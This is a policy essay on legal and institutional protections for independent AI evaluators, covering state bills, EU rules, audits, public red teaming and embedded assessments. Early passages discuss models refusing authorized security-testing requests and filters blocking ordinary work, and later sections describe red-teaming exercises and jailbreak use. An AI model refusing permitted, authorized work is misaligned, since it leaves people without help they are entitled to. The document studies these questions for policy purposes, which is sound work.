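Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten bills in seven states, including the four that became law, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found that none of the bills makes a researcher liable for anything or has a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

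The project's main concern is for people who use AI to test other systems. For example, if a security tester asks a model to interpret a scan of a client's network, a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to have its model refuse. Most of the bills give the developer no reason to check whether the client agreed to the scan.

Disclose.io calls this an inference, because nothing in the bills directs developers to refuse. It also concedes that developers were already refusing requests for help with hacking before anyone drafted the bills.

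Disclose.io accepts that no authorized test would come close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, but argues that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory cause such harm, so their filters will also block ordinary work. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared how often models refused requests for such work before and after a law passed. The argument also applies much more to tests of hacking or weapons than to tests of companion chatbots, because the frontier laws do not cover bad advice to one teenager.

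The wording of a bill could affect how cautious developers become. A Michigan bill covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which includes any use of AI, however closely a person directs it. California, New York and Illinois cover conduct with "no meaningful human oversight". That wording would not cover a tester who directs each step, but perhaps would cover one who starts an automated scan and leaves it unattended.

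### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as accessing a computer or network "without authorization", or beyond the authorization given, and impairing data or a system. A test the owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack, even if it accidentally crashes a server. An earlier draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 5* (2026), referred to "malicious activity" instead. Authorization is easier to prove than the absence of malice, because a tester can show a signed contract.

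Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but explains that it is not a safe harbor, which would forbid the developer to treat an authorized test as misuse. The definition only keeps such a test out of a category of risk, so a model could still refuse to help with the test, and the developer could still close the tester's account.

The definition has even less direct effect than this suggests, because it applies only within the act's section on employees, where it helps determine which dangers they can safely report. It would also do little for someone who violates the company's terms by testing the chatbot itself, since she is the one who lacks authorization.

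### Connecticut's rules for subscriptions and companions

Two other parts of Connecticut's act may be more useful to evaluators. Since October 2026, companies that sell AI subscriptions to state residents have had to disclose in writing any limits they may impose in response to a customer's conduct, and whether they have discretion to cut off access. An evaluator can learn from this notice how she might lose her account, but the company can still close it.

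From January 2027, operators of companion chatbots must use evidence-based methods to detect when a user expresses a clear risk of suicide, refer that user to help, and prevent replies that encourage self-harm. They must also publish their protocol for doing this. Evaluators can then test a chatbot against the company's own protocol, which is harder for the company to dismiss than a standard the tester invented. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, so that office is the place to send evidence of a breach.

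### Proposals for US law

Experts have advised California's government to protect outside evaluators. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for guidance. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, supported a safe harbor like the one security testers have, which would "indemnify public interest safety research". They did not endorse any particular bill.

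Three months later, legislators used much of this report in Senate Bill 53 but left out the safe harbor. The report had called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The law's opening findings repeat this sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. To satisfy the bill's opponents, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

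*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, made the most specific proposals for Congress. Congress had already told the Defense Department to pay outsiders for finding security flaws in AI models the department was adopting. The memo proposed extending these payments to "unsafe model behaviors". This change would have been modest because it covered only models the military planned to use.

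In the memo, Klyman and colleagues also proposed extending a safe harbor for researchers to generative AI. The safe harbor came from the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a social media bill that never passed. Extending it could have helped far more people than the military program, but they drafted legal text only for the military program, so they did not settle who would judge a tester's good faith.

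They also argue, too strongly, that safety testing adds no risk since foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws. A test that produces working instructions for a weapon creates something dangerous, even if an adversary could have produced them too. More convincingly, they report that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government required it. If so, voluntary promises will not cover the companies that evaluators most need protection from.

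In February 2025, Stanford HAI published a brief that called a safe harbor "a top priority for policymakers". The brief, the memo and the California report share contributors, so they are not independent endorsements. The three people who wrote the memo also worked on the brief, as did Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who worked on the California report. Broader support comes from the more than 350 researchers and advocates who signed the 2024 open letter.

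No federal bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to offer a general safe harbor for AI evaluation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect developers' employees and contractors, but not an outside researcher using a paid account. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing program for advanced models. The program could produce good evidence, but the bill would not protect people who run their own tests.

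### An older law on customer reviews

The Consumer Review Fairness Act, a federal law from 2016, may already help evaluators publish. It voids clauses in standard contracts that stop individual customers from reviewing a product or penalize them for doing so. The law covers performance assessments as well as ordinary reviews, so it could plausibly cover a report on how a chatbot answered 500 prompts. Anthropic would probably struggle to enforce its clause on reputational harm against an individual customer's honest report.

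The act protects the customer's review but not how the customer tested the product, so a company could still object that the customer used jailbreaks or gave a false age. It could also sue for defamation if the review was false.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. By August, its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

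Under that chapter, developers promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators who study systemic risks free access to their most capable public models, the versions of those models with the fewest safety restrictions, and any written reasoning the models produce. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They don't have to provide this access for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

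Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation should include suspending an account, which HackerOne's AI safe harbor does not mention.

The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

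As written, this protection is better than anything the same companies promise to the general public. Its main weakness is that it seems to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted, so someone who tests a model without applying first may have no protection. The phrase "adequate number" is also vague and could mean five people or fifty.

The code is also narrow in subject, concentrating on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, so a study of a companion chatbot's advice to unhappy teenagers would probably not qualify. An evaluator who suffered retaliation could complain to the European Commission's AI Office but probably could not enforce the code in court herself.

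### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 sets out two ways for researchers to get this data.

One route is for "vetted" researchers, who can request data that the public cannot see, such as figures on how a platform recommends posts. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and sends the request to the company. This route opened in October 2025, when detailed rules took effect.

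The other route covers data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers don't have to belong to a research organization to use it. Those at nonprofits qualify if they meet the conditions on independence, funding and data protection, which a careful freelancer might also meet.

The Commission can enforce these rights with fines. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

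Article 40 is much less useful to people who evaluate chatbots. It gives access to data but no right to test a product, and most chatbot conversations are private. It also applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and small companion apps are well below the threshold for designation. ChatGPT's search feature is far above it, with about 120 million monthly EU users reported by OpenAI in 2025. The Commission has been considering whether to designate it, and the current list shows whether it has done so. Chatbots inside a designated platform are already partly covered, so a researcher could ask X for the replies that Grok posts publicly there.

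### Countries that protect security researchers

In Belgium, people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission do not commit the hacking offenses listed in the law if they meet certain conditions. They must have no intention to defraud or cause harm, and must do only what is necessary to confirm a flaw. They must notify the organization and the national cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of finding the flaw and send a full report within 72 hours. They cannot publish without the agency's consent.

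Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must report a flaw immediately, and they may not profit from it beyond their normal pay. The law bans some methods, including phishing and overloading a system with traffic. Within ten days of the flaw being fixed, researchers must delete any data they obtained.

Both laws, like the US Justice Department's policy on prosecutions, protect only the search for security flaws. In Belgium, an evaluator would have a good case for protection if she made a chatbot reveal another customer's messages, but not if she found that it praised a teenager's plan to stop eating. However, she would be less likely to need a defense against hacking charges in the second case.

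The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime, with no defense for people acting in the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defense for researchers, but none seems to be in force yet.

### Is a law better than a company's promise?

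A law can bind the many companies that have made no promises to researchers, and it can remove criminal liability, which no company can do. But legislators often restrict a law to the largest companies, as the four states did, and companion chatbots from small companies may be the products that most need outside testing. A law also applies only within its jurisdiction, while a company can promise the same protection to evaluators everywhere.

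When a law protects researchers, a company cannot withdraw that protection after an embarrassing report, and a judge decides who acted in good faith. But a state safe harbor might not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government wants a federal framework that could override state laws on frontier AI. The first researchers to rely on a new law would also have to pay to argue over its meaning in court.

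Companies can act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, while Congress has not passed a general safe harbor in the two and a half years since the memo. A company can also adjust its wording when a new kind of test appears, while a legislature may take years to do the same.

People could abuse either kind of protection by posing as researchers. Belgium's 24-hour reporting deadline is a good safeguard, because honest researchers create a record before anyone accuses them, and criminals are unlikely to report themselves. However, researchers there also need the agency's permission to warn the public, which is reasonable for a flaw that exposes bank records but would be a bad rule for a chatbot that harms teenagers.

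A short law combined with more detailed company policies would probably work best. The law could bar civil claims against people who test publicly available AI products through their own accounts, do not access other people's data and tell the company what they found. It could also void contract terms that forbid such tests, as the 2016 act does for reviews. Companies would still have to decide how to handle suspended accounts and tests of dangerous abilities, for which a general right to test would be much riskier.

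### The example study

The four states' frontier rules barely help the hypothetical researcher, because the maker of the companion chatbot she is testing probably does not train frontier models. Connecticut's rules on companion chatbots help more with Part A. If the company serves users in that state, she can download its suicide protocol after January 2027 and check the replies to her 500 prompts against it. The state also has extra rules for users the company has reason to believe are under 18, so her claim to be 15 is useful evidence that they apply.

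She should send any failures to Connecticut's attorney general as well as to the company, although this would not protect her account. The act defines a user as someone who uses the chatbot within the state for personal purposes, so the company might argue that her test does not prove a breach. The attorney general could answer that by investigating how the chatbot treats real users.

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 should help a researcher publish her results if she writes as an individual customer. Her claim would be weaker if she set up a company or nonprofit and opened the account in its name, because the act protects individuals.

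None of these laws deals with her duties to the 200 participants in Part B. For Part C, she could not use Article 40 to get chat logs in place of the donated ones. Even if she joined a research organization, a small companion app would not have to answer her request.

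## What institutions could serve independent evaluators?

Institutions could vouch for evaluators, pay them or get them access they could not get alone. There are four main designs. In delegated access, a university, nonprofit or public body approves researchers on an AI company's behalf. In accredited auditing, qualified firms inspect AI companies, much as accountants audit company finances. In public red teaming, an organizer invites the public to attack models whose owners have agreed to the test. In the fourth, associations of evaluators and government institutes set standards for testing. Some members of these associations now work inside AI companies.

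| Question | Delegated access | Accredited auditing | Public red teaming | Associations and government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in? | Researchers whom a partner organization approves | Mostly accredited firms and their subcontractors | Any adult resident, in the US pilot | Mostly established organizations |
| Who pays? | Companies give credits; partners do the screening | Usually the audited company | Probably the organizers and their government partners | Donors or taxpayers |
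| What access do they get? | The company's API, through the partner | Internal systems, records and staff | Selected models for a limited time | Anything from public products to work inside a company |
| Who reviews the ethics? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who carries the legal risk? | The partner answers for misuse | The auditor, unless a safe harbor applies | Low for everyone, because the owners agree to the tests | Each organization |
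| What becomes of the findings? | The researcher reports and publishes them | The company's board gets the full report and the public a summary | The organizers analyze and publish them | The evaluator publishes them, sometimes after the company's redactions |

### Delegated access

In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues suggested that AI companies let trusted outside organizations decide who may test their models. Each organization would receive API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the company, and share them with researchers it approved. If someone misused a key, the company could trace it to the organization, which would be responsible. The company would have less reason to suspend testers over alarming prompts, because the organization would already have checked who they were.

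The proposed starting point was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that shares computing power and other tools with researchers. AI developers were already donating credits through it in 2024. NAIRR would help choose the first partners, which could include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons.

A large company will sometimes let a university act as an intermediary between it and the people studying it. Meta, for example, gave outside researchers access to data about its users through the University of Michigan. But this is only modest evidence that the arrangement would work for AI testing, because red teamers try to make a live product do something embarrassing, while researchers who use a data archive analyze what the company has agreed to release.

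Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics. A partner could show just as much favoritism, because it answers for misuse and so has good reason to approve people it already knows and can discipline. A university, for example, could easily vouch for its own doctoral student but would probably hesitate over a freelancer who wants to send a chatbot 500 messages about self-harm.

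A partner could reduce this problem by judging study plans instead of affiliations and publishing how many outsiders it accepts. It could also give researchers it doesn't know API keys with low spending limits, then raise the limits for those who follow their plans.

### Accredited auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper inspections of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims. Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence to place in the result.

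| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | More of the model's workings, internal records and staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, major decisions as they happen, and any area of concern | Several million dollars a year |
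| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as rough estimates. In January 2026, they thought that auditors could already work at the first level and might soon reach the second, but that the top two levels needed more research. At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They could expect to catch a company determined to deceive them only at the fourth level.

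The audits would cover some of the same harms that small evaluators study, including emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. But the paper is mainly about frontier developers. It does not directly address the problems of auditing companies that build products on someone else's model, such as many makers of companion chatbots.

A small team could carry out a first-level audit if a developer gave it access. Accredited organizations would carry out audits from the second level up, with limits on how much they depend on one client and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and could face penalties for leaks. People without accreditation could do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, under a lead auditor.

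An unaffiliated evaluator might find paid work on an audit of an AI company. She would have more access than an ordinary user account provides, but the lead auditor would be responsible for the scope and the conclusions. The company's board would normally get the full report, while the public might see only a summary.

Audited companies usually pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

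The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them through an industry fee and assign them to companies. Assigning auditors would largely stop companies from choosing lenient ones. But the fee would be optional, so the companies that most need an audit might not join.

Auditors could also be sued. They have much less money than AI developers, and a company might blame them if a critical report hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a safe harbor for auditing and good-faith safety research that covers both lawsuits and account suspensions. They would limit it carefully, because if a law shielded both the developer and the auditor, an injured user might have nobody to sue.

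Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits. Large frontier developers will need one every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This should create steady work for auditors, but the law will not require audits of small companion apps. California legislators dropped a similar requirement.

The experts who would set up this system also stand to gain from it. Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and several of his coauthors work for evaluation organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their expertise makes the proposal better informed, but they have less reason to worry about who it would leave out.

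### Public red teaming

Public red teaming has the lowest barriers to entry. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence, then a nonprofit, ran with government partners in 2024.

The first took place online in September and October with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They competed to make three language models misbehave in invented settings, by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or suggest nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

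For the second exercise, the organizers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers, about 7% of those who had enrolled. The testers spent up to three days at a cybersecurity conference attacking AI office software. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The testers worked in two teams, looked for six kinds of risk, and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for this kind of testing.

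The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for new tests, which Singapore's government is pursuing.

Enrollment figures show public interest, but not that the exercises worked. The paper doesn't report how many flaws people found or how many the companies fixed. Several of its authors also worked for Humane Intelligence or its partners. The best argument for the design is probably that a developer's staff cannot know what people everywhere would find harmful. For example, someone who grew up in Jakarta can spot an insulting stereotype that a team in San Francisco would miss.

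Public red teaming is also legally safe for participants who follow the rules, because the systems' owners have agreed to the attacks. But organizers choose the questions, and companies decide whether to take part, so a company with a dangerous product can stay away. Spoilers are also a very mild subject, and organizers would need far more safeguards before asking hundreds of volunteers to write as suicidal teenagers.

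The permission also ends with the event. A participant who finds something worrying on the last afternoon cannot necessarily keep testing at home.

### Associations of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organizations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit research lab founded and chairs the forum. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company that supplies the system must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

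The members' independence is disputed. Bak-Coleman, who also studies industry ties in academic research, traces their funding in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. He exempts a few members, including the Center for Democracy & Technology.

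*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the standard itself. AEF-1's employment question covers whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, but does not specifically cover recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR answered "No" to the employment question on its checklist. That answer was correct, and METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, but the question did not cover them. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

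Another of his examples is Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI has chosen as an outside assessor. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement.

These ties do not show that any particular report was biased, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. Evaluators also need funding, and a donor who owns shares in an AI company probably influences them less than a client who is paying for the report. Still, the forum should add questions about recent work and job offers, which would be easy to do.

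### Government institutes

Government institutes avoid some of these conflicts because taxpayers fund them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, represented by their institutes or governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI.

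The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since been renamed and now focuses on the science of measurement. This may produce better tests, but it also shows that public bodies can change their priorities when governments do. Unaffiliated researchers can use the network's guidance but can't join, because its members are governments.

Governments may also influence who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the skills and independence evaluators need. If the resulting criteria emphasize degrees and secure offices, developers could use them to turn away small evaluators who ask for access under the EU's code of practice. Criteria based on past work would be fairer to small evaluators.

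### Does deep access shut out critics?

People who see a company's secrets need vetting, confidentiality agreements and money. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they favor established organizations and could exclude the unaffiliated critics who most need a safe harbor.

OpenAI's program for placing outside assessors in its offices is a good test of this worry. The November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which are organizations with staff and a track record.

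Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one such arrangement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use several OpenAI models, including at least one that is not publicly available, and read internal safety tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

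Transluce says it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a valuable protection because it lets readers judge how far to trust the conclusions. A freelancer with a $20 subscription, by contrast, sees none of OpenAI's internal tests but needs nobody's approval to publish what she learns from the public product.

Even approved assessors get less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI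 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

People who respond to the worry about exclusion usually argue that both kinds of evaluator are needed. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, describes work inside companies as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement. Transluce takes the same view of its pilot.

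This reply is right about what the public needs. An assessor inside OpenAI can check whether the company ran the safety tests it describes. Outside researchers can check what happens when a lonely person uses the app at midnight, study subjects the company would rather avoid, and criticize the assessors, who are unlikely to criticize themselves.

But outsiders could still be worse off in practice. The forum's letter has five detailed conditions for embedded evaluators, including access, publication and protection from retaliation, but only one sentence about access for everyone else. Companies could answer a critic by saying that approved experts have already examined the model, and donors could prefer to fund organizations with better access.

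Safe harbors could become narrower too. Brundage and colleagues want to protect independent researchers as well as auditors, provided they follow "established best practices". If that phrase came to mean accreditation, a parents' group that tested a chatbot carefully could lose its protection. Legislators should base protection on what a tester does, and require credentials only for access to internal systems.

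Companies can support both kinds of evaluator. A developer that has the resources to work with embedded assessors for months can also promise not to sue people who test its public products or suspend their accounts.

### Ethics boards, legal defense and insurance

None of the four designs, as their supporters describe them, includes an ethics board open to outsiders, a legal defense fund or insurance for evaluators. Delegated access comes closest to providing ethics review, because a university partner already has a board. Longpre and colleagues do not ask partners to open their boards to approved outsiders, though a university responsible for a tester's conduct might well require the tester to go through its board.

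The forum's letter comes closest to proposing a defense fund. It calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions, but these protections are for evaluators working inside companies. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurance at length, but mainly to clarify whether AI companies' own policies cover harm from AI.

EFF, the digital rights group, has long advised security researchers who receive legal threats, and the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit, launched in 2023 to help pay for their lawyers. Someone who tests a chatbot for bias may not count as a security researcher, so she should ask about eligibility before she needs help.

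A shared ethics board would cost little compared with AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues give $300,000 as the low estimate for a basic audit. That would pay for about 80 reviews like the one for Part B of the example study at BRANY's price of $3,690, or about 170 at the University of Southern Maine's prices.

A review board for independent evaluators could reserve seats for a clinician, someone who understands chatbots, and people who have taken part in AI studies. Evaluators should not make up most of the board, because they might be too forgiving of one another. For privately funded work outside the Common Rule, the board could also consider whether publishing the results would be dangerous. AI companies could help fund the board but should have no say in which studies it approves.

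A defense fund could be useful even if it rarely paid for a trial. A company that threatens a freelancer can expect her to give in because she cannot afford a lawyer, and it would be much less sure of this if a fund might pay for one. The fund would need to publish its conditions so that evaluators could tell before testing whether it would be likely to support them.

Insurance is probably the hardest of the three to arrange. Insurers base prices on past claims, and almost no good-faith chatbot testers have been sued. A policy might also exclude deliberate breaches of contract, which a red teamer may commit. An association could still negotiate a group policy for more familiar risks, such as a claim by a participant who was hurt.

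### The example study

Delegated access would suit Part A best. The hypothetical researcher could send her 500 prompts with much less fear of losing her account if a partner approved them and the chatbot's maker had joined the program. The partner would have to arrange ordinary app accounts as well as API keys, because the researcher is testing the app and not only the model behind it.

An accredited auditor might hire her to write and run the same prompts, but probably only for a frontier developer's chatbot, and she would need the lead auditor's agreement to publish anything. In a public red teaming event, hundreds of people could write more varied messages than she could alone. But she would have to persuade the company to take part and the organizers to use a much darker scenario than film spoilers.

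The AI Evaluator Forum can help an independent evaluator immediately because its checklist is public. She could fill it in and publish it with her results, adding any recent work or job offers it does not cover. Readers could then compare her independence with that of a much larger organization.

Part B needs an ethics board, so only a partner with its own board would help much. The other designs don't include ethics review for her 200 participants. A public red teaming event would also be a bad place to recruit them, because people who enter a contest to break a chatbot are unlikely to react to it as lonely users do.

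For Part C, she already has the chat logs from donors, so she needs no access from the company. A university could instead hold the logs, much as Michigan did with Meta's data, and let other researchers apply to study them after she removes the names. Her donors would have to agree to this before they sent anything, and she could no longer promise to delete the text early.
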